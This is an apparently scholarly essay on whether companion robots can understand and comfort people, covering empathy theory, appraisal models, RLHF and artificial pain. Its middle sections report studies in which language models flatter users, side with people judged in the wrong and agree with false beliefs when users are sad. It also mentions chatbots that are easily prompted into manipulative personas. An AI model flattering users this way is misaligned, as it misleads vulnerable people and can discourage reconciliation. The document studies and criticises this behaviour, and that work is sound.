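The case for giving a comforter moral understanding starts from the fact that guilt usually involves a belief. The widower feels guilty partly because he thinks he did something terrible. If the belief is false, a comforter can relieve some of the guilt by showing him why. If it is true but exaggerated, she can help him see what he did and did not do. She has to know which it is, and he has no good reason to take her word for it. Hills points out that most people find it odd to defer to others on moral questions but see nothing wrong with advice they can assess for themselves. The widower should not believe he is innocent just because a machine said so. But if the robot reminds him that his wife refused the ventilator and asks whether he could have respected her any other way, he can reach that conclusion himself.

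Indirect evidence suggests that such reasons help. According to Relias Media, Wendler and Rid's review found that knowing which choice fitted the patient's preferences was the factor that most commonly eased the burden on surrogates. The robot would give the widower this same reason. But these surrogates may have been calmer because they had faced an easier decision, and hearing a robot repeat the reason weeks later is different from knowing it at the bedside.

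Talking with experts does not reliably prevent regret either. Among the 748 surrogates for intensive care patients, those whose relatives had received a palliative care consultation reported about three points more regret on a hundred-point scale. This may be because doctors ask for these consultations in the hardest cases.

Reasoning may also fail to relieve some self-blame. *Decision-Making Processes in Surrogates of Cancer Patients*, based on eight interviews in Taiwan, describes people who blamed themselves by reflex. One thought that none of it would have happened if she had not gone on holiday. She had not reached this belief through evidence, so evidence might not change her mind. Moral understanding seems most likely to help a man who is asking whether he did wrong. If "I killed her" is closer to a cry of grief, he may need company more than an answer, and a robot that started explaining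 patients' rights would be unbearable.

### Does moral understanding require empathy?

The eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith would have doubted that a robot without feelings could understand any of this. On Hume's view, reason can establish what the wife said and when she died, but nobody finds wrongness in these facts without feeling disapproval. He thought such feelings depend on sympathy, through which one person's emotions pass to another, and that people correct for favouring their friends by taking a more general point of view. Smith thought of sympathy as imagining oneself in another person's situation, and held that people sympathise even with the dead. On his account, a person could see that overruling the unconscious wife would be wrong by imagining being in her place and resenting it on her behalf.

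Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) offer a modern version in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*. They argue that moral decisions require empathy because moral questions concern other people's welfare, and nobody can answer one without understanding how a choice affects others. This is a good argument for cognitive empathy, which they call crucial "at the very least", but it does not show that a robot has to share anyone's feelings. They also imagine an AI that prevents a likely extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half the people who catch it, and suggest that most people would object by thinking of themselves and those they love. But a robot could object that nobody had consented to the virus, and it would need the same idea of consent to see why the wife's refusal mattered.

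Other writers contrast attunement with rules. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, want compassion to guide a machine's moral decisions, and they criticise a "checklist" approach that counts an act as ethical if it follows certain rules. The widower's decision could pass every item on a hospital's checklist while he sat there in tears. A robot that relied on the checklist would fail seriously as a comforter, but it would still be right about whether he did wrong. Shaun Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, expects a robot counsellor without empathy to seem unmoved or condescending. This worry is also mainly about how the robot would treat him, and less about whether it could judge correctly.

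The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgement rests on emotion, but denies that the emotion has to be empathy. In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011), he points out that people condemn acts with no obvious victim to empathise with, and acts in which they are the victims. Such judgements can rest on anger and guilt instead. Gonier and colleagues cite another of Prinz's essays to support their view, but his position supports only their claim about emotion.

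Paul Bloom goes further, arguing in his book *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing people's feelings often makes moral judgement worse. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it favours whoever is near or appealing and neglects everyone else. In one experiment he discusses, people who had imagined the feelings of a sick girl on a waiting list for treatment were more willing to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. A robot moved mainly by the widower's suffering could make a similar mistake. If he ignored his wife's wishes, the robot would tend to tell him that he did nothing wrong, because he is present and in pain and she is dead. Smith could reply that a good judge also imagines the wife's position, but something other than the widower's pain would have to prompt the robot to do so.

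Research on psychopathy tests the question more directly, since psychopathic people typically have little affective empathy. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others. He asked them whether moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, would be acceptable if the person in charge allowed them. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. The psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction, and they mentioned the victims' suffering less often than the others did. Blair's question resembles Hills's test of a changed case, so the result suggests that people need to respond to distress to learn why harming someone is wrong.

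However, the offenders mistakenly treated breaches of convention as wrong even with permission, as someone might if he hoped to look reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) reported a better test in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version that left less room for making a good impression. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some component traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. The study does not show that psychopathic people have full moral understanding, because someone can sort acts correctly without being able to explain the difference. But it greatly weakens the argument that moral knowledge requires shared feeling.

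In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett notes that psychologists attribute a lack of empathy to both autistic people and psychopaths, yet autistic people are often conscientious. Many work out explicitly what they owe to others and hold themselves to it. Kennett concludes, as Immanuel Kant did, that moral agency depends more on caring about what one has reason to do than on sympathy. Her argument is encouraging for people who hope to build moral robots, since robots would also have to reach moral conclusions by explicit reasoning. It has a gap, though, because difficulty in reading other people's feelings is not the same as indifference to them. An autistic man might miss the signs that his neighbour is grieving and be very upset when he finds out. His case shows that a person can be moral without quick cognitive empathy, but it doesn't settle whether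 someone could be moral without concern for others.

A robot may need concern for others more to act on moral understanding than to have it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens must be able to understand, apply, and act from principles of justice. Observers can check the first two abilities. Acting from a principle requires a commitment that lasts even when breaking the principle would be advantageous. A robot might understand why a widower deserves the truth but still flatter him because flattered customers renew their subscriptions.

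The widower's reaction gives designers another reason to care about emotion. In studies with chatbots and robots, Lee (*Interactional Morality*, 2021) found that whether people believed a machine could be moral depended more on its displays of feeling than on its displays of thinking. The widower might therefore ignore a sound explanation from a robot that seemed unmoved. Its makers could solve that problem by giving it a sadder voice, but the voice would make it more convincing whether or not it was right.

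### Teaching a robot to ask moral questions

In *The Incorporation of Moral-Development Language for Machine-Learning Companion Robots* (2019), Patrick Plaisance and Joe Cruz of Pennsylvania State University propose a robot that encourages moral thinking without needing any moral understanding of its own. They start from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. Young children think about punishment, and then about what they can get in return. Later, people look to their group's approval and to law and order. A minority go on to judge the rules themselves, first by whether they serve society and finally by universal principles such as equal human dignity.

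Plaisance and Cruz want a companion robot to place what a person says on a spectrum from self-interest to social obligation, and then reply with language from the social obligation end. The robot would mostly ask questions. They compare it to Woebot, a therapy chatbot. When a user told Woebot that he felt like punching his boss, it brought up the common error of assuming that we know what other people are thinking. Their proposed robot might instead ask how the punch would affect everyone else at work. Plaisance and Cruz do not describe a working version or a trial.

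The questions are modeled on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people read moral dilemmas and rate which considerations matter most. In one dilemma, which is close to the widower's, a dying patient in pain begs her doctor for enough morphine to end her life. One consideration that counts as higher reasoning is whether society can allow mercy killing "and still protect the lives of individuals who want to live".

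This is an excellent question for a seminar, but it would be appalling to ask the widower three weeks after the funeral. When he says "I killed her", he is, if anything, feeling his obligation to his wife too heavily. He is not being selfish or immature, and he does not need the robot to turn his attention to society. The method would work better if he had ignored her wishes and was defending himself with "I couldn't take any more of it." A gentle question about what she had wanted might then shift his attention from his own exhaustion to what he owed her. But to choose the right question, the robot would have to know which situation he was in, and it could not learn that from a scale running from self-interest to obligation.

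Plaisance and Cruz also write that "what matters is not the final decision made" but the quality of the reasoning. That restraint keeps a robot from preaching to its user. But the widower cares most about the final decision, because he wants to know whether it was wrong. Plaisance and Cruz's scale also raises a problem of bias. They report that religious people and political conservatives tend to score lower on it, so a robot built around it might treat a devout widower's faith as a stage he should outgrow.

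Still, the preference for questions is sound. If the robot asked what his wife had said about hospitals, it would learn the fact it most needs, and he would hear himself say it.

### Would written limits be enough?

A more cautious designer might not try to give a robot moral understanding. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that developers do not have to show that a system has genuine moral understanding before releasing it, because what counts is whether people can trust it to speak and act acceptably. For the widower, the makers could write a few limits, such as that the robot must never say that anyone is or is not to blame for a death. It should acknowledge his pain, offer to ring his daughter or a bereavement counsellor, and alert someone at once if he talks about dying. ElliQ's makers already use written limits for some sensitive topics.

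These limits would stop the robot from falsely absolving him if he had ignored his wife's wishes, and regulators could read the limits. Hills's work even offers some support for this approach. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Peter should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he cannot see why. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement sometimes do better to follow someone with better judgement. If a robot's judgement is as unreliable as Peter's, it should follow its designers.

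But Peter can ask about the particular man he has just met, whereas the designers set their limits before they had heard of the widower. A rule against discussing blame is not neutral for everyone. If he says "I killed her" and the robot answers, "That sounds very hard. Shall I ring your daughter?", he may take the reply as agreement. Even applying the rule takes some understanding. The robot would have to recognise that "I should have fought for her" is about blame, although the word never appears, and that "I blame the traffic" probably is not.

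Human help has limits too. Patricia saw what she called "umpteen" counsellors, and none helped. Gregory searched in 2017 for therapists who specialised in people who had killed someone by accident and found none. A widower should have less trouble finding bereavement support, but he may want to talk at two in the morning, when nobody is available.

The strongest reason to limit the robot is that it hears only the man's side. It cannot check what his wife said, and he may misremember it. Moral understanding would not correct a false account, so it makes sense to forbid the robot to pronounce him innocent or guilty, and to have it bring in someone who knew them both. Within those limits, understanding would still make a difference. Suppose the robot asks what his wife had wanted, and he says, "She made me promise." A robot that understood why this mattered could tell him that he had kept his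 promise, while one that only followed the limits could only offer again to ring his daughter.

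## How do present machines produce empathic replies?

An eighty-year-old woman tells her companion robot, in an unsteady voice, "My daughter forgot my birthday, so I've told her not to come at Christmas." A good reply would acknowledge that she is hurt without telling her she did the right thing. From the 1990s, engineers mostly tried to produce such replies by writing explicit rules about emotions. Many robots now use a language model instead.

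### Rules for working out what someone feels

Tahir, Shah and Abu-Khalaf (2023), in *Artificial Empathy Classification*, describe a standard workflow for artificial empathy in which a machine recognises an emotion, analyses it to choose an action, and carries out that action. In a robot of the older design, a camera and microphone would record the woman's face and voice, and a program trained on labelled recordings would estimate that she was probably sad. Another program would work out why. A controller would then choose the robot's words, expression and posture. The robot might lower its head and say, "I'm sorry to hear that."

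To work out why, many systems use an appraisal model, which derives emotions from how someone judges events. The best known is OCC, named after the initials of Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. In OCC, an event pleases or displeases people depending on whether it serves or frustrates their goals. The woman wants to be close to her daughter, and the forgotten birthday suggests that she isn't, so the model would infer distress. OCC also covers reactions to what people do. It treats anger as distress combined with disapproval of somebody's action, which would explain why the woman cancelled Christmas.

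The robot can apply the same model to itself. In a version from DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the program uses numbers between −1 and 1 to represent how desirable an event is and how much the machine likes the person it affects. A bad event produces pity if the machine likes that person and gloating if it dislikes them. The model captures the logic of pity quite well, but the robot's concern for the woman is a single number that a programmer sets. If he changes it from 0.8 to −0.8, the robot will gloat over the birthday instead of pitying her.

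Somebody also has to specify for the model what people want. *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013) describes a program that gives emotions to characters in computer games. The developer writes down each character's goals and marks how events affect them, and the program derives the OCC emotion. This is practical in a game because the developer decides what can happen, but nobody can do it for everything that might happen in a kitchen. *Computational Emotion Models* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams) identifies this as a general problem, since robots need to generate emotions in a wide range of situations and designers have tended to build for specific ones. To handle the remark about Christmas, an engineer would have had to foresee that a mother might turn away the daughter she longs to see.

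### The perception-action model

Many of these systems are structured overall around the perception-action model, a theory of empathy by the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal. It holds that when we see someone in a certain state, our own brain patterns for that state become active and start to produce matching responses. Someone who sees a child trap a finger in a door will wince before thinking about it. More deliberate kinds of empathy build on this automatic reaction.

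Lim and Yalçin describe an engineering version in which one part of the system perceives emotion, another expresses it, and a behaviour controller connects them. A simple controller sends the detected sadness straight to the robot's face, so the robot looks sad when the woman does. This resembles emotional contagion. A more elaborate controller uses the appraisal model first, and the robot might look concerned and ask about the daughter. Lim and Yalçin stress that the level of empathy depends more on the controller's processing than on the resulting expression.

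The theory is one of shared feeling because people respond to a feeling they see in others through their own capacity to have it. Engineers kept the theory's structure but left out this capacity, so in these robots one program passes the label "sad" to another. Designs based on artificial pain try to supply the missing capacity.

### What the earlier machines achieved

The SEMAINE project developed the Sensitive Artificial Listener, an animated character that watched and listened to a person in real time and gave feedback with its face and voice. Lim and Yalçin report that users preferred it to a version with an expressionless face and voice, and found it more engaging and appropriate. Users also preferred iCat, a robot with a cat's face, when its expressions and movements were empathic. In a longer study of children playing with an iCat, Leite and colleagues (2014) found that empathic behaviour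 could keep the children interacting for longer and make them feel more helped and valued.

Players found it odd when the game character MAX cheered for its opponent, but when it responded to frustration with a calming gesture, it reduced their negative emotions. In another experiment, an animated character's facial expressions alone made it seem to share people's feelings, and adding words did not help significantly.

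Most of these results concern what people liked, and even a mediocre expressive face can be more likeable than a blank one. Devillers (2020), in *From traditional man-machine interfaces to empathic machines*, reports a more sobering test in a nursing home. Her team introduced more than fifty people, with an average age of 85, to Nao and Pepper, two humanoid robots that detected emotions and adjusted to them. The residents were curious and amused but did not think the robots understood them.

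### How a language model learns to console

A language model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, and people who write about forgotten birthdays often go on to write about being hurt. The model can therefore respond to the woman's hurt without a separate program to identify the emotion, even though her sentence contains no word for a feeling.

Developers then train the model further on examples of the replies they want. One collection, Empathetic Dialogues, contains 24,850 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. Its creators tried adding a predicted emotion label to the first person's words, much like the older design. In the results that Tahir and colleagues reproduce, the label did not help. Human raters gave one type of system 3.16 out of 5 for empathy with the label and 3.25 without it, and another type 3.44 with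 it and 3.76 without. These systems were tiny by present standards, but the result suggests that the words already contained most of the information the label could add.

Builders lose some control in exchange. An engineer can trace an OCC robot's pity to the numbers that produced it and correct them. A language model has no comparable setting for how much it sides with the woman against her daughter, and its training may push it to take the woman's side.

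### Why ratings can reward flattery

Developers usually then train the model on raters' choices between pairs of replies. Sometimes another language model makes the choices, following written principles. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to score any reply, and developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. If raters like agreement, the model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

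Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's ratings. In an idealised version of the process,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model would side with the woman in 30 per cent of its replies and gently question her decision in the other 70 per cent. If the replies that side with her all score one point higher and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of siding with her by about 2.7, and the model will do so 54 per cent of the time. If β is 2, the figure is 76 per cent. So a modest preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The formula also works the other way: if raters prefer the gentle question, training makes flattery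 rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake or replies that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, generated 64 replies of each kind per question, and scored them all. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent, and on those questions the reward models would push a language model towards error.

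Raters may choose an agreeable reply because they share the user's mistake, or because it seems kinder even though they know it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. If they are right, a robot that learned from its owner's approval would be especially prone to flattery. The woman, for example, is unlikely to reward a reply in defense of her daughter.

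One proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. But the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses someone only through what it emphasises.

Flattery about a person's conduct is even harder to detect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply can contradict someone and still flatter them, as when a person says "I think I did something wrong" and the machine answers "You did what's right for you."

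Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The models tested included GPT-4o, and companies have since replaced many of them, so the rates may have changed.

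The findings on how flattery affects people are less likely to be out of date. In one of the team's experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a non-flattering one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A robot that told the woman she was right to cancel Christmas might prevent a reconciliation, and she would probably still think well of the robot.

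### Training a model to sound warm

Making a robot sound less friendly does little to protect people from the effects of flattery. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people read replies to imagined quarrels, flattery had much the same effect in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one.

However, training a model to be warm can change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They added expressions of empathy, informal wording and phrases that validated the user's feelings. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations, without using any ratings, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

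The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a sad user says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions are between 4.9 and 8.6.

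To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn warmth and inaccuracy together because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another. If so, models could learn flattery from human writing as well as from ratings. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

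A robot's makers may instruct an existing model to be warm instead of retraining it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested this on two models and found smaller and less consistent increases in error than with retraining. All the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better. The pattern is still worrying for companion robots, because owners are most likely to want warmth when they are sad, which is when the warm models made the most mistakes.

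### Putting the model in a robot

Robots such as ElliQ combine a language model with microphones, a speaker and a moving body. Commonly, one program turns speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it while the body nods or turns. Unless the model takes in sound directly, it receives the woman's words but not the tremor in her voice. A separate program can estimate her emotion and pass the estimate to the model, which brings back part of the older design.

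Each step takes time. Lim and Yalçin write that keeping a robot's behaviour in time with a person's is still a significant challenge because of processing delays, limited hardware and the difficulty of making the parts work together. A friend would nod or murmur while the woman was still speaking. If a robot sits motionless for three seconds after she mentions Christmas, she may think it disapproves, and she may have started talking again by the time it says something kind. A designer could let a simple controller produce the nods while the language model composes a sentence. But the robot would then nod before it had processed what she said, and a nod at "I've told her not to come" could look like approval.

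Speech recognition can also get a single word wrong. If the program misses "not", the language model receives "I've told her to come at Christmas", and the robot may tell the woman how lovely it will be to see her daughter. A more fluent and cheerful reply would make this worse. The studies of flattery and warmth used text, so they don't cover this source of error.

Her face and voice could mislead the robot as well. Devillers wrote in 2020 that machines could interact with people only "with a wide margin of error", and Tahir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems claiming to read emotions were generally not accurate or dependable. Recognition has probably improved since then, but some difficulty would remain even with perfect sensors. As Devillers explains, an emotion involves a feeling, a bodily reaction and an outward expression, and people suppress or exaggerate the expression depending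 on their culture and who they are with. The woman may smile as she mentions Christmas because she does not want pity. Parkinson's disease can make a cheerful person's face look blank.

A high score on an emotion recognition test may not show that a program can tell what people feel. If onlookers labelled the faces in the test, a program that matches their labels has learned what onlookers would guess, which may differ from what the people shown felt.

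Even a good detector would often give false alarms in daily use, because most moments are not distressing. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the moments when the woman is distressed and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. If she is distressed in 50 moments out of 1,000, it will catch 45 of them and give 95 false alarms, so about two in three of its alarms will be false. A robot that offered condolences at every alarm would soon be tiresome. It would do better to ask her how she is, because her answer would give the language model more reliable information than her face.

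## Would a robot that can be hurt care about human pain?

A companion robot might tell from a retired teacher's groan that her hip hurts when she gets out of her chair. The robot has never had anything like pain itself, and some researchers think it would be a better companion if it had. They want to give robots artificial pain, an internal signal of actual or threatened damage that changes what the robot does. The term applies whether or not the robot feels anything.

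### Asada's hypothesis

Minoru Asada thinks that a robot could develop empathy, and eventually morality, if its development began with pain. Asada, in *Artificial Pain*, presents this as a working hypothesis, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into the robot.
2. The robot develops the equivalent of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Through them, the robot feels pain when it sees someone else in pain.
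3. Emotional contagion, affective empathy, cognitive empathy and concern develop from this shared pain.
4. An early form of morality emerges, which Asada calls proto-morality.
5. The robot can become a moral agent, and people then owe it moral treatment too.

Lawmakers would then have to consider the robot's legal position.

In people, one set of nerve pathways conveys where a pain is, how strong it is and what it is like. Another makes the pain unpleasant, so that the person wants it to stop. Asada wants a robot to have both kinds of pathway, along with a way to damp the signal, as happens in people when a rub or a kiss eases a bumped knee.

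*Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (Asada, 2019) divides the development of empathy into seven stages, based on how well the robot distinguishes itself from others. At first it cannot make this distinction. It then separates itself from its surroundings, becomes aware of itself, and fully distinguishes itself from other people. In the last three stages, it can think about itself as it would about someone else, regulate its emotions from that standpoint, and control its emotions towards its own group and outsiders.

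Self-awareness would turn contagion into affective empathy, because the robot could then register that the pain it had caught was the teacher's.

The robot would learn how to help from its own injuries. Each time it was hurt, it would store what had happened and why. When it later saw someone in a similar situation, it would share the pain, recall the earlier episode and choose an action that might bring relief. If it had once trapped its hand in a drawer and freed it by opening the drawer, it would know to open the drawer for a woman whose fingers were caught in it. It would know much less about how to help if she also had a worn hip. She might need a new joint, as a robot with a worn one would, but the robot would learn nothing from waiting for a spare part about what it is like to sleep badly for eight months because of pain.

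### The soft sensor and Affetto

So far, Asada's team has built part of the first step, a soft touch sensor. It consists of a silicone cylinder with a rubber disc inside, and four flat coils on a flexible circuit board. The disc contains iron particles, so the coils' electrical properties change when pressure on the cylinder moves the disc. A computer can use these changes to estimate the force in three directions. The researchers rubbed the sensor with a finger and hit it with a hammer, and the hammer produced a sharper signal.

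A blow produces a sharper signal than a stroke, so a robot could treat the blow as pain and the stroke as ordinary touch. But the sensor covers only the sensory side of pain, and the sharper signal doesn't itself make a blow bad for the robot.

For mirroring, Asada relies on earlier models. In one, which Nagai and colleagues published in 2011, a robot infant at first sees too poorly to distinguish its own movements from other people's, so it links both to the same motor commands. The link remains when its sight improves, so seeing someone else move activates the commands for its own movement. In another, a robot infant begins with only pleasure and displeasure and learns from a caregiver to separate happiness, surprise and anger.

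These models concern movements and emotional expressions in general. For pain, Asada writes that engineers still have to connect its sensory side to its unpleasant side, make the robot recall its own pain when it sees another's, and get it to act to reduce the other's pain. He thinks the model of how empathy develops is in place, but says that producing moral behaviour is, for now, "the story of fantasy".

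In February 2020, Asada reported that his team had connected soft touch sensors to Affetto, a realistic robotic child's head. According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, Affetto can convert touch and pain signals into emotional facial expressions. Asada suggested that this system might eventually lead to robots that recognise pain in the elderly people they look after.

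The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio was not persuaded that Affetto was a step toward a robot that feels. He compared it to a robot that smiles when someone talks to it, and called it "a device for communication of the machine to a human". If Affetto grimaces when it is hit, it does so because engineers connected the signal from the blow to that expression, and they could have connected it to a smile instead.

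Damasio is right about Affetto, but his objection doesn't rule out Asada's hypothesis, since Asada presents the robot as an early component. The objection does raise the question of what else a robot would need. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels bad about the battery. They suggest routing such states through a central hub, modelled on the brain's insula, which would mark each one as good or bad before it affected the robot's behaviour. This would make the robot's reactions more consistent, but marking a state as bad is still some way from minding it. Lim helped to build a basic robot of this kind, whose caregivers praised, scolded and comforted it.

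### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want to build machines that have to maintain something like homeostasis. In living things, this means keeping internal conditions such as energy and temperature within the range that survival requires. A chess program has no such need. It pursues a goal that its programmers chose, and it loses nothing by failing.

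The proposed robot would be made of soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut through its skin would threaten what lay underneath, and the robot could detect the damage and start a repair. The proposal holds that feelings in living things express how the body is faring and help to guide behaviour, and that a machine that had to keep itself going might develop an equivalent. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot whose owners keep it charged, connected and at a comfortable temperature would not need such feelings. Most companion robots now in people's homes are looked after in this way.

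Man and Damasio also co-wrote a 2023 paper with Christov-Moore and other colleagues warning about sociopathic machines. They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing responses, and had neglected feeling. Damasio describes the alternative in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, where he says that an empathic AI must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

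The evidence for the danger is weak. Crable reports that Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, has found it easy to prompt chatbots into psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personas, while prompts for unusual kindness left them fairly neutral. But Lulla had no chatbots with feelings to compare them with, so her results cannot show that a lack of feeling was the cause. A language model might take on a murderer's persona just because it was trained on many thrillers.

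Misselhorn noted that a psychopath also has purposes of his own, while a machine's purposes come from its designers. Man and Damasio's robot would have purposes of its own because it would have to protect itself, and its interests could conflict with the teacher's. If it cared about itself but not about her, their design would have made it more like a sociopath.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a robot's concern for itself could extend to a human. They consider mortal agents, meaning agents that can reach states from which they can never act again. To avoid such states for long, an agent has to keep many options open, and other agents can add to or reduce those options. If agents depend on one another enough, each does better in the long run by keeping the others able to act.

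They add that such an agent has no fixed boundary around itself. If another agent is reliable and its behaviour fits closely with the first agent's own, the first may come to treat it as part of itself and look after it as it looks after itself.

The argument from mutual dependence gives a robot the least reason to help the people who need it most. A healthy owner can charge the robot and have it repaired. As she weakens, she can do less for it, and a robot that valued her for the options she preserved would have less and less reason to stay with her. The idea of an expanding self might still cover her, but illness can disrupt the coordination it depends on, since a woman with dementia may not recognise the robot she sat with yesterday.

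### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested in simulation whether agents that look after themselves will also look after each other. Their agents learned by reinforcement, which means that they tried actions, received rewards and gradually did more of whatever increased the total. The reward for each step was

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

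Drive measures how far an agent's internal state is from its ideal level, and β is a scaling constant. Food is therefore much more rewarding to a hungry agent than to a full one.

The simplest test imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, controls the food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until the agent gets food. The possessor can eat the food, which sets its own energy to high, or pass it, which sets its partner's energy to high. The game ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

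Yoshida and Man gave high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, and defined drive as the negative natural logarithm of desirability. An agent with high energy has a drive of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and one with low energy has a drive of −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

In some versions they added homeostatic coupling, which makes one agent's internal need depend partly on another agent's internal state. The possessor's drive then became

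D = D_self + w × D_partner

where w is the weight on the partner's need, which they set at 0.5.

Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the possessor eats, it keeps its high energy and the partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the partner recovers, but the possessor runs a 10 per cent risk of going hungry. Its own expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. Coupling adds half of the partner's drive to each figure. Ignoring later steps, the possessor faces this choice:

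| Action | Expected drive without coupling | Expected drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass the food | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Lower drive is better, so the uncoupled agent holding the food eats it, while the coupled one passes it to its partner. Passing would be the better choice here whenever the partner's hunger has a weight above 0.1, because the partner would otherwise certainly go hungry, while an agent that passes the food has only a one in ten chance of going hungry itself.

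Yoshida and Man ran the training 20 times under each of four conditions. In the first, the possessor had no coupling and no information about its partner. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could observe the partner's energy. In the third, which they call affective empathy, it had the coupling but could not observe the partner's energy. In the fourth, it had both.

The games stayed short without coupling, even when the possessor could see that its partner was hungry, but both agents survived longer with it. A coupled possessor that could observe its partner was better at passing food when the partner needed it. One that could not observe its partner passed food very often as a precaution. This resembles the clumsiness of concern without cognitive empathy, though it still kept the partner alive.

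In another, harder test, the possessor had to move along a row of five squares to collect food at one end and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In one version it also had to work out the partner's need from an outward expression, which consisted of five numbers calculated from the partner's energy. The same fixed formula generated both agents' expressions. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. People do something similar when they judge how someone feels by asking what would make them look that way themselves.

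When the possessor had only cognitive empathy, the pair survived for about 350 steps on average, compared with 2,147 with coupling alone. With both, the average was 2,625 if the possessor observed the raw expression and 2,812 if it observed the decoded energy. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step, and the test ended if either agent's energy fell below −1, so a partner that started at the ideal level of zero and received nothing would last about 333 steps. The possessors with only cognitive empathy therefore seem to have let their partners starve.

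In a third test, both agents could move around an open field, but accidents occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help. In one run, an agent collected food and took it back to a partner that had run out of energy and could not move.

### What made the agents help

All these agents had needs they could fail to meet, but only the coupled ones helped. So in these tests, the capacity to be hurt did not produce care by itself. The agents helped because of the coupling, which Yoshida and Man wrote into the reward. They acknowledge this and conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need an additional mechanism before they will help.

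The agents learned much on their own, such as when to stop eating and set off with the food. But the partner's hunger affected their behavior only because a programmer had set w at 0.5. A programmer similarly sets how much an OCC robot likes its owner.

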